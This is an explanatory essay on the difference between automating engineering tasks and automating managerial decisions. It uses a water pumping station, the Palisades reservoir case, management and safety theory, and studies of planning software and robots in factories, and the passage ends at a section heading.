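# Automating engineering tasks and automating managerial decisions in complex systems

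## Engineering tasks and managerial decisions: what each kind of automation takes over

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. In a large technical system (a water network, a warehouse or a power grid, for example), some of that work is physical or technical, such as moving goods, steering a vehicle or keeping a voltage steady. The rest is deciding things such as what the system should aim for, who does which job, how much risk to accept and when to stop. Machines have long done much of the physical work. Software now makes some of the decisions too, sometimes where people still do the physical work.

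An *engineering task* changes or maintains a system's physical or technical state to meet a given goal. A *managerial decision* is a choice of goals, limits, resources, assignments or authority that other people or machines in the system then work under. Job titles do not determine the category. Choosing how much water a town keeps in reserve is a managerial decision even when an engineer makes it, and a manager who opens a valve is doing an engineering task.

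Running a town's water pumping station involves both engineering tasks and managerial decisions. A pump lifts treated water into a tank that supplies homes and fire hydrants. A controller switches the pump on and off to keep the tank's water level between two limits. Managers decide how much water to reserve for fires, whether a worn pump can wait for repair, which crew to send, and when to restrict supply.

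### How the controller holds the level

Engineers call the controller's work a *control loop*, a cycle of measuring a quantity, comparing it with a target (the *setpoint*) and acting to reduce the difference. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, lists the parts as sensors, a controller, actuators (the valves, switches and motors that do the physical work) and the signals that pass between them. A water tank usually has two setpoints, one at which the pump starts and a higher one at which it stops. The gap between them keeps the motor from switching on and off every few minutes.

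Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that the tank is 45 feet deep and each foot holds 10,000 gallons (about 38,000 litres). The pump delivers 400 gallons a minute, starts when the water falls to 27 feet and stops when it reaches 32. One evening might go like this:

1. A sensor in the tank measures the depth as 27 feet and sends the reading to the controller.
2. The controller compares the reading with the lower setpoint and signals the pump to start.
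3. The town is cooking and washing, and draws 600 gallons a minute. Control engineers call such an outside influence a disturbance. The tank loses 200 gallons a minute even with the pump running, so the level keeps falling, by 1.2 feet an hour.
4. New readings arrive, all below the upper setpoint, and the controller leaves the pump on. After two and a half hours the level is down to 24 feet.
5. Late at night the town draws only 200 gallons a minute. The level climbs by 1.2 feet an hour, reaches 32 feet just before dawn, and the controller stops the pump.

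The equipment for controlling a well pump automatically is simple and old. The Washington State Department of Health's *Drinking Water Tech Tips* (2008), a guide for small water systems, describes float switches or electrodes in the tank, a box that reads them, and a second box that starts and stops the pump. Alarms sound if the water gets too high or too low, and a switch marked "hands-off-auto" lets a person take over.

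### Where the setpoints come from

The controller did not choose 27 and 32 feet. Each number is a sum of smaller quantities, and people settled several of those. In a 2001 fact sheet the National Drinking Water Clearinghouse, an information service at West Virginia University, divided a tank's contents into layers by purpose. For the hypothetical town they could look like this:

| Layer, from the bottom up | Purpose | Gallons | Depth in the tank |
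|---|---|---|---|
| Dead storage | None: the water sits too low to reach customers at a usable pressure | 40,000 | 0 to 4 feet |
| Fire reserve | Two hours of hydrant flow at 1,000 gallons a minute | 120,000 | 4 to 16 feet |
| Equalizing storage | Covers the hours when the town draws more than the pump delivers | 110,000 | 16 to 27 feet |
| Operating storage | The band between "pump on" and "pump off" | 50,000 | 27 to 32 feet |

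A rule of thumb from the same fact sheet sets the equalizing layer at about 22 percent of the largest daily demand in a small residential area, here 500,000 gallons. The fire reserve depends on which fires the town wants to be able to put out. The Clearinghouse gave typical volumes of 60,000 gallons for scattered housing, 120,000 for built-up housing, 480,000 for light commercial districts and 960,000 for commercial ones, and told engineers to follow local requirements.

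The water utility may not hold the *decision right*, the recognised authority to make the choice. Under the Washington Administrative Code, a utility may let its fire reserve overlap with the standby water it keeps for breakdowns, and store only the larger of the two volumes, unless the local fire authority requires it to add them together. Suppose the town wants 100,000 gallons of standby water. If the volumes overlap, that water fits inside the fire reserve and the setpoints stay the same. If the fire authority objects, the tank needs ten more feet of water, and the setpoints rise to 37 and 42 feet. A technician enters the new setpoints, and the controller runs as before. If the town then decides to protect a light commercial district, the fire reserve alone comes to 48 feet, which is more than the tank can hold, so the town has to build something rather than change the setpoints.

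Keeping the tank as full as possible carries a health risk. California's environmental agency and five other state bodies explain in CalEPA's *Palisades Fire and Water Supply Analysis* (2025) that stored water gradually loses its chlorine, which allows bacteria such as legionella to grow, and that adding more chlorine produces harmful by-products. Deciding how much water to hold for fires therefore means weighing the risk of running short against the risk of unsafe water, and a level sensor measures neither risk.

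The other decisions affect the control loop in different ways. The choice to repair a worn pump now or next month determines what equipment the controller can use. If the last working pump fails with the tank at 27 feet on a day of heavy use, the water above the dead layer lasts about eleven hours, and the town will have used its fire reserve by then. The choice of crew determines how much of that time passes before work starts. It also affects the setpoints, because the Clearinghouse tied the size of the emergency reserve to repair time. Restricting supply limits the disturbance. A ban on garden watering that cut the evening draw from 600 to 450 gallons a minute would slow the fall in the tank's water level from 1.2 feet an hour to 0.3.

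A real case on a much larger scale began in Los Angeles in early 2024, when the city's water department found a tear in the floating cover of the Santa Ynez Reservoir, which can hold 117 million gallons of drinking water above the Pacific Palisades neighbourhood. The department proposed draining the reservoir for the repair, the state's water board agreed, and the department sought competitive bids for the work. The reservoir was still empty on 7 January 2025, when the Palisades Fire broke out and hydrants lost pressure.

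All of those were managerial decisions, and a controller that held levels perfectly would have had no part in them. It is less clear whether they changed the outcome. CalEPA found that the main pipe was already carrying 37,000 gallons a minute, its maximum and four times its normal flow, and that a full reservoir could have added only 5,500, or 15 percent. Burned houses were also leaking water from broken pipes, and the agencies judged it unlikely that the extra flow would have kept up the pressure for very long. That estimate of time is less certain than the calculated limit on flow, because the state had no data on the exact demand. The water board, which had agreed to the draining, also helped prepare the analysis. The trade-off has since returned. KABC's *Palisades reservoir that was empty during fire is dry again* (2026) reported in April that new tears in the cover had put the refilled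 reservoir out of service.

### Three versions of the station

*Engineering automation* means that a machine carries out an engineering task without a person doing each step. In the station described so far, the controller runs the pump all night with nobody in the building, while a superintendent sets the levels, plans the repairs, sends the crews and declares the watering bans.

*Managerial automation* means that a machine makes a managerial decision, which takes effect unless a person intervenes. In this version of the station, the switch is set to "hands", and an operator watches a gauge and works the pump by hand. A program sets the levels at which the operator starts and stops the pump, draws up the rota, postpones the pump repair until after the dry season, and announces a watering ban at five in the morning. The superintendent can *override* any of these decisions, which means replacing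 it with her own.

*Decision support* is software that informs or recommends while a person still decides. Here a program analyzes vibration readings from the pump, forecasts that a bearing will fail within a month, and suggests a repair date, but the superintendent decides whether to book a crew. Such uses are common in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes. The guidance includes a fictional assessment of software meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, where the risk is that wrong forecasts could lead to premature equipment replacement.

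Decision support and managerial automation may differ very little technically. With one setting changed, the same program, making the same bearing forecast, books the crew for Tuesday unless the superintendent cancels. The booking no longer needs the superintendent's approval. The definitions depend on whose act puts the decision into effect, not on how much thought goes into it, so a superintendent who approves every suggestion unread is still formally the one who decides.

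CISA and its partners made a slightly different main distinction, between AI that makes recommendations and AI that directly influences control. They advised operators to put recommendations through their existing procedures for approving changes, and to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They also wrote that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. This advice fits a program that opens valves, but it applies less clearly to one that postpones repairs, because that program doesn't control equipment directly even though its choices determine whether the pumps work.

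Since a machine can take over either kind of work without the other, there are four possible arrangements:

| | People make the managerial decisions | A machine makes the managerial decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **People do the engineering task** | *Neither automated.* An operator works the pump by hand, at levels the superintendent has chosen. | *Managerial automation only.* An operator works the pump by hand, at levels and on shifts that a program has set. |
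| **A machine does the engineering task** | *Engineering automation only.* A controller works the pump, at levels the superintendent has chosen. | *Both automated.* A controller works the pump, at levels a program has set, and the program also schedules repairs and restricts supply. |

Decision support belongs in the left-hand column because a person still decides. A real station will rarely fit in one cell. A program might set the night-time levels while the superintendent still decides the repair schedule, so placing one task and one decision at a time is safer.

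### Why the difference could matter

The two kinds of automation could differ in how much they can improve performance. A better controller holds the water level more steadily, saves someone a night shift and perhaps wears the pump less, but it cannot deliver more than 400 gallons a minute or maintain a reserve it was not set to keep. In the Palisades, the pipes and pumps had reached their capacity, so finer control would not have supplied the missing flow. A program that makes managerial decisions can change the targets and the equipment, so it can do more to improve the service or to damage it.

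*Oversight* is people's ability to notice, understand, stop and correct what a system does, and to hold someone responsible for it. At the station, a fault in the control loop is usually easy to notice. If a float switch sticks, the water passes an alarm level within hours, and an operator can switch to manual control. But a fire reserve that is too small sets off no alarm, because the tank level matches its setpoints, and the first sign could be a hydrant running dry.

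Speed, however, may make automated control riskier than automated managerial decisions. CISA warned that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. By contrast, if an automated system postpones a repair for two months, people have that long to reverse the decision, provided someone is responsible for reviewing it.

Responsibility is harder to trace when a decision takes effect by default. "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," the agencies wrote, and they recommended logging AI decisions under an identity separate from any human user's. Such a log would show that the program postponed the repair, but not whether the fault lay with the superintendent who let the postponement stand, the manager who bought the program or the company that sold it.

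Overriding the program also requires someone who can do the work. The agencies warned that staff who rely heavily on AI to run equipment may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. Planning skills could be lost in the same way. A superintendent who has not drawn up a repair schedule in five years still has the authority to replace the program's schedule, but she may no longer know which pump repairs can safely wait.

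## How theory separates the two, and where the line blurs

At the pumping station, the line separated work towards a given goal from choices that other people or machines then work under. Since the 1960s, management scholars, standards bodies and safety engineers have drawn their own lines, mostly for other purposes, such as deciding which computer systems a company should build or how to prevent explosions in chemical plants. They used different criteria, so the same decision can count as managerial in one scheme and routine in another.

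### Purpose and procedure

Robert Anthony, a Harvard accounting scholar, sorted managerial work by its purpose in *Planning and Control Systems* (1965). *Strategic planning* is deciding on the organisation's objectives, the resources for reaching them and the policies that govern those resources. *Management control* is making sure that people use the resources effectively and efficiently to reach the objectives. *Operational control* is making sure that people carry out specific tasks, such as making a particular part, effectively and efficiently. It leaves less room for judgement because managers have already set the tasks, goals and resources through management control.

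Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations solve problems, had sorted by something else in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). A decision is *programmed* to the extent that it is routine and a definite procedure exists for it. It is *nonprogrammed* to the extent that it is new, important or hard to pin down, so that people fall back on general problem-solving. Simon meant these as the ends of a continuum, and rank plays no part in it. A mechanic puzzling over a strange noise has a nonprogrammed decision to make, and a chief executive renewing a standard lease has a programmed one. (The economist Luis Garicano's model of hierarchy, in which workers pass the problems they can't solve up to managers, ties difficulty back to rank.)

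Gorry and Scott Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, quoted both men's definitions and crossed the two schemes. They preferred "structured" and "unstructured" to Simon's terms, which to them implied too much dependence on the computer, and gave examples of each combination:

| | Operational control | Management control | Strategic planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Structured** | Reordering stock | Comparing costs with the budget | Choosing a factory site, or a mix of oil tankers |
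| **Unstructured** | Scheduling jobs on a workshop's machines | Preparing the budget | Buying another company, or planning a new product |

They also took from Simon the idea that a decision has three phases: finding the problem, working out possible answers and choosing one. If rules cover all three, a machine can do most or all of the deciding. If rules cover only one or two, the decision is semi-structured, and a person and a machine can share it.

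The table separates a decision's importance from the difficulty of automating it. Choosing a factory site is strategic, yet the choice could largely be made with a model. Scheduling jobs on machines is a shop-floor decision, but in 1971 there was no good method for automating it. Gorry and Scott Morton did think, however, that most of the decisions senior managers cared about were unstructured.

*An experimental validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton framework*, a laboratory study with MBA students, supported the framework's assumption that different types of system need different kinds of information. That finding is useful for designing a database, but it isn't evidence about what happens when a machine starts making the decisions.

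### Layers and loops

Factories needed a more concrete scheme because the computers that run machines have to exchange data with the computers that handle orders and accounts. ISA-95, a standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA), divides a company's work into numbered levels, which ISA defines by the activities that take place in them. Level 0 is the physical process. Level 1 equipment senses and manipulates that process, and level 2 systems monitor and control it. Level 3 covers production management, including detailed scheduling and dispatching work, and level 4 covers business planning and logistics.

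The levels also differ in pace. The OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, a reference page from an industrial software body, gives level 4 a time frame of months, weeks and days. Each level has some form of control and its own definition of "real time". At level 3, "real time" means information within a few seconds of a shop-floor event, while at level 4 a daily report may be quick enough.

The boundary between levels 3 and 4 marks where data is exchanged, not where engineering ends and management begins. ANSI's *Enterprise-Control System Integration* (2025), the catalogue entry for the current edition, describes a standard for the interface between those levels, meant to make terms consistent and connections cheaper and less prone to error. Level 3 includes many managerial decisions, such as who does which job next, and companies use software to automate work on both sides of the boundary.

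The MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson describes every level of a system as a control loop. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) defines a controller as a person or machine that has a model of the process below it, issues commands based on that model, and updates the model from feedback. Safety depends on constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and losses occur when the parts of a system interact in ways that violate them. Managers are also controllers, and for them Leveson ties responsibility to the controller, authority to the commands it may give, and accountability at least partly to the feedback.

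Her example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after its catalyst had been replaced, and were warming it with liquid ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and produced gas, a reaction everyone involved had believed impossible. An automatic protection system then closed the route to the flare. Its designers meant it to keep liquid out of the flare, but it also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices.

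None of those protective devices had failed. But the catalyst's composition had changed over the years, and nobody had repeated the tests for reactions. Operators without the necessary experience had written the start-up instructions. The process control system was configured for normal running and gave operators little or no help with a restart. The automated equipment worked as designed, within limits that people had set badly. The official accident report gave few reasons for those choices, so Leveson had to guess at some of them.

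### How much the machine does

A third approach grades the machine's share in a decision, regardless of the decision's level. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, reprints their ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the option before carrying it out. At level 7 it acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the human. Designers can apply the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

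Decision support becomes managerial automation between levels 5 and 6, where the computer stops needing approval and acts unless a human objects in time. The scale is therefore useful for describing how a decision takes effect. Cummings says that it deals with authority, in the sense of who makes the final decision, but it distinguishes only between "the human" and "the computer". It doesn't record which human held the decision right or what the decision was about. For example, level 6 includes both a controller that gives an operator ten seconds to stop a pump from starting and a program that gives a superintendent ten days to stop a repair from being postponed.

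### One delayed repair

Suppose that the town's station has two pumps and a bearing in one of them is wearing out. Replacing it would take the pump out of service for three days at the driest time of year, so someone, or some program, puts the repair off for two months. Replacing the bearing is an engineering task. Putting it off is a managerial decision, because the crew, the operator and the controller all then work with a less reliable pump. The older schemes place the delay like this:

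| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where the delay belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Simon | Whether a procedure exists | Programmed, if the utility has a vibration limit that triggers repairs. Nonprogrammed, if it has never had a worn pump in a drought |
| Anthony | Purpose | Operational control, as the timing of one task |
| Gorry and Scott Morton | Purpose and procedure | Semi-structured operational control: software finds the fault and lists possible dates, and a person weighs the risks |
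| ISA-95 | Activity and time frame | Level 3 as maintenance scheduling, but level 4 going by the two months |
| Leveson | Place in a hierarchy of control loops | A command from whoever has authority over repairs, unsafe if it leaves the town without a dependable pump |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | The machine's share | Anywhere from 1 to 10, depending on how the new date takes effect |

The most serious disagreement is over how big this decision is. Its purpose was small, since the superintendent only meant to avoid paying overtime in a busy month, but its effect may be strategic. For two months the town depends on one good pump during the fire season, which may be less protection than the fire authority thought it had agreed to. Anthony's scheme has a place for choices about how much risk to accept, but this choice never reached the people who make them. Leveson's scheme handles the problem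 better, because an analyst using it starts from the constraint (at least one dependable pump) and looks for any command that could break it, however minor the command looks.

The schemes also differ on whether automation changes the kind of decision. If the utility writes down a vibration limit, the decision to delay moves from nonprogrammed to programmed on Simon's continuum. Its classification under Anthony's and Leveson's schemes stays the same, because its purpose and its place in the hierarchy have not changed. On the scale of Parasuraman and colleagues, the decision moves only when a machine starts applying the limit.

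All of these accounts assume that there was a decision to classify. *Making Choices Rational* argues that particular social ideas about what a decision is underlie both organisation theory and AI research, and that the two fields in turn influence how people decide. But many repairs are delayed without anybody choosing to delay them, because a part is late or the crew is busy. A scheduling program would probably change that, since it has to enter a date or leave a visible blank. Automating the decision could therefore create a record where there was none.

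### Bainbridge's ironies, for operators and for managers

The best-known argument about how automation affects the people left in charge concerns operators. In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves operators the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, even when designers act on the view, common among them, that operators are unreliable and automation should remove them. These tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

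Physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, but after months of only monitoring, they may overshoot like a beginner. Knowledge of the process fades too, and people gain it only by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. Operators taking over also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but in an emergency there is no time for that.

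Monitoring is also hard, because even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a restatement of this argument, adds that unskilled monitors wouldn't know what to look for.

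Bainbridge called it impossible for an operator to check in real time that a computer is following its rules correctly when it makes decisions. If engineers can fully specify a decision, the computer makes it faster than a person can and takes more into account. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should override the computer's.

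Bainbridge drew mostly on studies of process operators and pilots, so applying her argument to managers is an inference, although she began to extend it that way herself. She pointed out that a supervisor called in to help, like an operator, can't take over without having kept up the relevant knowledge and skills. She also wrote that scheduling and diagnosis need practice, as manual control does.

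Part of the argument doesn't apply to managers. A superintendent who reviews a list of repair dates on Monday mornings isn't watching a quiet screen, so the half-hour limit has little to do with her. She also usually has days to act. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective under it, so a manager is better placed than an operator, at least until an emergency requires a quick decision.

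The loss of knowledge does carry over to managers, and it may be worse for them. An operator who opens a valve too far sees the result within minutes, but a superintendent who postpones a repair waits months to learn whether that was wise, and learns little if the pump happens to survive. If knowledge comes from use and feedback, the superintendent had less of it to start with, and a program that takes over the routine cases removes most of her practice.

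Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. A maintenance program could do the same by shifting work from the worn pump to the good one. Customers would notice nothing while the good pump wore out as well.

The task is still impossible, though for a different reason. The superintendent has time to recalculate a repair date or ask an engineer for a second opinion, but she has no independent way to measure whether the town is carrying the right amount of risk.

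Checking also takes time. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) applies Bainbridge's concern to the reviews companies carry out before they buy or release software, and argues that automating most cases can still increase the total work. Suppose the superintendent of the pumping station spends 100 hours a year deciding repair dates, with 40 hours going to eighty easy ones and 60 to twenty hard ones. A program then takes over the easy ones. If she spends 20 hours checking its dates and 25 maintaining its rules and records, her total rises to 105 hours a year, and the decisions she still makes herself are all hard.

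### When the goal becomes a formula

Perhaps the whole distinction only reflects what people have not yet managed to write down. Gorry and Scott Morton observed in 1971 that the line between structured and unstructured decisions moves over time. Reordering stock had once been the job of a well-paid middle manager, whose skill could make a big difference to profits. Then companies adopted a formula for the economic order quantity:

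order quantity = √(2 × yearly demand × cost of placing an order ÷ yearly cost of storing one item)

Under the standard order-quantity formula, a company that uses 1,200 parts a year, pays $50 per order and spends $3 a year to store each part should order 200 at a time. Gorry and Scott Morton wrote that, for standard items, such rules did better on average than most human decision makers.

The delayed repair can go the same way. Say that repairing the pump now costs $20,000, including the hire of a temporary pump, and that waiting two months cuts the cost to $8,000. The chance that the pump fails before then is 10 percent. If L is the loss that a failure would cause, waiting is cheaper on average when

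8,000 + 0.10 × L < 20,000

which means when L is below $120,000. A program can estimate the chance from vibration readings, do the sum and book the crew. It measures, compares with a threshold and acts, just as the pump controller does. On this view, "managerial" is simply a name for engineering that nobody has finished yet.

Canale's experiment gives the objection some support. He created 300 fictional projects, each of which had to pass a series of reviews by staff from departments such as legal, security and purchasing. Each review could end in anything from approval to refusal. These are managerial decisions, because they determine what the project's staff may do next. An ordinary rule-based program got all 1,700 reviews right when Canale gave it the rules and the facts in a structured form, so once the rules were written, the decisions needed neither a manager nor an AI. The best language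 model he tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got 95 percent of reviews and 77 percent of complete projects right.

But somebody had written the rules, and somebody also has to set L. If L covers an emergency repair and some water tankers, it might be $60,000. Waiting then costs $14,000 on average, and the program delays the repair. If L also includes a 1 percent chance that a serious fire breaks out while the pump is down and does an extra $20 million of damage, it rises by $200,000. Waiting then costs $34,000 on average, and the program books the crew at once. The vibration readings and the arithmetic are the same in both cases. The results differ because the utility counts its customers' houses among its own losses only in the second case, a choice that doesn't depend on the readings.

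The main reply to the objection is that someone must still choose the formula and answer for it. Kaliardos and Hansman make a related point in *Semi-Structured Decision Processes* when they apply "structured" to how a decision is made, not to the function it serves. They list moral judgement and responsibility among the reasons for not reducing a decision entirely to rules. Canale treats authority as a separate condition. A system that gives the right answer still needs a mandate to act on it, and the organisation that delegates the work stays accountable.

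If another formula were used to choose L, perhaps one based on insurers' figures, someone would have to adopt that formula too. The chain of such choices ends with a person or body that holds the decision right, such as the town council. This argument explains responsibility well, but it describes the utility's daily work less well, because one choice of L might govern hundreds of repair dates over ten years, long after the people who made it have retired.

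Formalising the decision also doesn't change its effects. The crew still has to turn up on Tuesday, and the town still depends on one good pump. If a decision is managerial when others must work under its result, the booking remains managerial even when a formula produces it.

That test has a weakness, because engineers often let one controller set the target for another. A tank-level controller might set the flow that a pump-speed controller then maintains, and nobody would call that management. The difference seems to be that the tank-level controller only converts a given goal into a flow target, while the repair formula trades off things people value against each other. This is a matter of degree, and scheduling power plants by a cost formula falls somewhere in the middle.

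The reply is harder to apply to programs that learn from examples. Kaliardos and Hansman class neural networks as unstructured because nobody explicitly prescribed their behavior in operation. Suppose a program learned to set repair dates from twenty years of the utility's records. People chose the records and the measure of success, so in a sense they chose the formula. But no line of the program would contain the value of a burned house, so the council would have trouble finding out what it had agreed to.

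### Four questions to ask of a real system

Since every scheme leaves some cases unclear, it is more useful to ask about the particular decision than to argue over its label.

1. *What does the output change?* A signal to a motor changes the water level. A repair date changes what a crew does and how much risk a town carries. The answer should come from the actual effects, because a program sold as a maintenance scheduler can end up setting the level of fire protection.

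2. *How soon does an error show?* It could take hours, as with the stuck float switch, or months, as with a bad postponement. Slow errors leave more time for correction but give people less to learn from.

3. *Who can refuse or reverse it?* The superintendent may have ten days to cancel a booking, while the mechanic who receives it may have no say at all. It matters whether the person with the right to object also has the time and knowledge to use it, and at what point it becomes too late. Nobody can bring a repair forward after the pump has failed.

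4. *Who answers for it?* Once a formula sets the repair dates, the council that approved the value of L joins the superintendent and the program's buyer and seller as a candidate. If the utility settles this before the program starts work, the person concerned has a reason to check the formula. If it waits until a hydrant runs dry, each of them can point to one of the others.

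## Factories: planning software, design software and robots

Factories automated much of their physical work long before most other workplaces, and economists have surveyed them closely enough to show who makes which decisions. This makes them a good place to study whether automating an engineering task changes the management around it. Luis Garicano's model of hierarchy gives researchers a way to measure this.

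### Passing the exceptions up

On a production line, a feeder might jam every hour, while a batch of steel that keeps cracking might turn up once a year. Training a worker to solve a problem costs money however rarely the problem occurs, so a firm can save by training everyone to solve the common ones and employing a few managers who know how to solve the rest. But those managers spend their time answering questions instead of producing anything.

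Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, set out a simplified version with one layer of workers and one of managers. (The journal *Management Science* published the study in 2014.) A manager's *span of control*, the number of people who report to her, comes to

s = 1 / (h × (1 − F(z)))

- *s* is the span of control.
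- *z* is how far a worker has learned to go down a list of problems that runs from the most common to the rarest.
- *F(z)* is the share of all problems that fall within that range, so 1 − F(z) is the share that workers pass up.
- *h* is the cost of helping: the fraction of a manager's time that one worker would use up by asking about everything.

Suppose h, the share of a manager's time needed to handle all of one worker's problems, is 0.1. If workers solve 80 percent of problems themselves, each takes up 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 percent, of the manager's time, and she can manage 50 of them. If they solve 90 percent, each takes up 1 percent, and she can manage 100. This fairly small gain in what workers can do halves the number of managers the firm needs.

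Software that makes it easier for workers to find answers widens the span, because they solve more problems themselves and ask less. Software that makes it easier to ask managers lowers h, but it also gives the firm less reason to train its workers. If h drops to 0.05 and workers still solve 80 percent of problems, the span is 100. If the firm also cuts training until workers solve only half, the span is 40, and managers deal with 50 percent of problems instead of 20. Easier communication should therefore take decisions away from workers, but it could widen or narrow the span.

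In the model, a jammed feeder and next week's rota are both problems that someone has to solve. The model can predict who deals with them, but it doesn't distinguish engineering tasks from managerial decisions. Telling those apart depends on which problems the researchers measured.

### Planning software, design software and intranets

Bloom and colleagues tested the model on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked who really made various decisions, without telling them that the answers were being scored. The "non-production" decisions, which either headquarters or the plant manager could make, were how much to invest, whether to hire a permanent shop-floor worker, which new products to introduce, and how to handle sales and marketing. The "production" decisions, which either managers or workers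 could make, were the pace of work and who did which task. Nearly all of these, including the pace of work, are managerial decisions.

The researchers then matched the answers with an information company's records of the technology each firm used. Planning software (enterprise resource planning, or ERP) puts a company's data on orders, stock, machine failures, staff and finance into one system. Design software (CAD/CAM) helps workers and engineers design parts and plan how machines will make them. Both make information easier to obtain, while intranets, the private networks that connect a company's sites, make communication easier.

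| Technology | Plant manager's autonomy from headquarters | Workers' control of pace and tasks | Plant manager's span of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning software | Higher (0.192) | Not part of the main test | Not part of the main test |
| Design software | Not part of the main test | More likely, by about 10 percentage points | Wider, by about 28 percent |
| Intranet | Lower (−0.188) | No statistically clear difference | No statistically clear difference |

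The autonomy figures are in standard deviations, which measure how widely firms differ. Firms that used planning software throughout gave their plant managers modestly more autonomy than similar firms without it, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The results for design software look larger, but they depend on few firms, because only about 3 percent of the sample used it. A typical plant manager had about seven direct reports, and design software was associated with about two more.

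Planning software was associated with more freedom for plant managers and intranets with less, which helps to rule out other explanations. If both technologies mainly helped plants coordinate with each other, both should have increased managers' freedom, and if both mainly gave headquarters a better view of its plants, both should have reduced it. A tendency for well-run firms to buy more technology and trust their managers more wouldn't explain the negative result for intranets.

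Still, firms may choose their software partly because of how they already make decisions, so Bloom and colleagues used geography to get closer to cause and effect. SAP, the market leader in planning software, started in Walldorf, Germany, in 1972, and firms close by were more likely to adopt such software. Distance from Walldorf should have no other bearing on how much a plant manager may spend. If plant managers further away have less autonomy as well as less planning software, the software is the likely reason. The researchers found this pattern in 161 firms in continental Europe. With this method, they estimated the effect of planning software at 1.876, about ten times the estimate from the simple comparison.

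An effect that large is hard to believe. Distance predicted adoption rather weakly. The F-statistic, the usual test of whether the prediction is strong enough for this method, was about 5, and econometricians generally want at least 10. When the researchers counted only SAP's own products, the F-statistic rose to between 10 and 11, and the estimate was similar (1.770) but less precise. They also checked that distance did not predict a firm's size, skills or use of intranets. It seems that the direction of the effect is fairly secure but its size is uncertain.

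None of this is evidence about software that makes decisions itself. Bloom and colleagues describe an exhaust factory that loses its filter supplier to a fire. The planning software supports the plant manager by listing the remaining filters, the half-finished work and the waiting orders, but the manager decides which customers to serve first and looks for another supplier. In a separate survey of German and Polish firms, IT managers agreed more strongly that planning software gave top managers better information (3.8 on a five-point scale) than that it passed their instructions down faster (2.8). Some firms may also have let the software reorder stock by formula, but the records show only whether a firm had the software.

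The study treats automation as a rival explanation with a different prediction. Suppose workers used to solve the most common 80 percent of problems, and a machine now solves the most common 50 percent. Workers keep the next 30 percent, and managers still handle the remaining 20 percent. Automation should therefore shrink the workers' share, whereas workers with design software made more of the decisions. This counts against automation as the explanation for these firms, but it doesn't show what happens in a factory where machines do take over the work.

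### Robots in Canadian firms

Robots are a much clearer case of engineering automation. *The Robot Revolution* (Dixon, Hong and Wu, 2021) studies Canadian firms that bought them. *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon, 2020), a version for the national statistics agency, gives the detailed figures. Canada makes hardly any robots, so customs records show which firms acquired them. The researchers linked those records to tax data on 168,729 firms and to a government survey of 3,981 workplaces that covered 2001 to 2006. The robots did work such as welding car bodies, placing components on circuit boards, tending plastics machinery and stacking pallets.

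Total employment rose at firms that adopted robots. Relative to each firm's first year in the data, it was 1.06 in the year before adoption, 1.17 in the year of adoption and 1.21 five years later. But by 2004, adopters had half as many managers as in 2001, while other firms had 96 percent as many. Adopters hired fewer new managers and lost more of their existing ones, and those who stayed had more people under them.

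The firms that adopted robots may have added jobs partly at their rivals' expense. Lynn Wu, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton, her business school's publication, that any job losses in the data came from firms without robots, which had become less competitive. The robots also may not have caused the hiring, since a firm with many orders might hire people and buy robots in the same year.

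In 2003 and 2005, workplaces in the survey also reported who normally made certain decisions, and Dixon analysed the answers on training and on the choice of production technology. As firms invested more in robots, training decisions moved from managers to ordinary employees, and the choice of technology moved from managers to business owners or corporate headquarters. In both cases the managers' loss was almost the same size as the other group's gain.

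Engineering automation had changed who held the decision rights over training in robot programming and over robot purchases, but people still made both decisions. Something similar could happen at the town's pumping station. Once an automatic controller runs the pump, the council might insist on choosing the next controller, and the operators might settle among themselves who learns to use it. The superintendent would then lose both decisions even though neither had been automated.

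Dixon's figures don't show why the two decisions moved in opposite directions. A robot costs a lot and commits a firm to a way of working for years, so owners may want to make that choice themselves. The people who work beside the robot every day may know best what a new colleague has to learn. Dixon argues against the explanation that firms were merely cutting surplus managers, because the remaining managers should then have had more work and more authority to do it, but they had less.

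Moving the choice of technology up to owners and headquarters staff could be a problem for oversight, because they usually see less of the shop floor than the managers who used to choose the machines. A manager who notices that a robot is unsuitable may now have to persuade somebody else to replace it. But headquarters can compare experience across several sites. The study does not measure whether the choices got better or worse, or whether faults took longer to correct.

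### Why robots might leave less to manage

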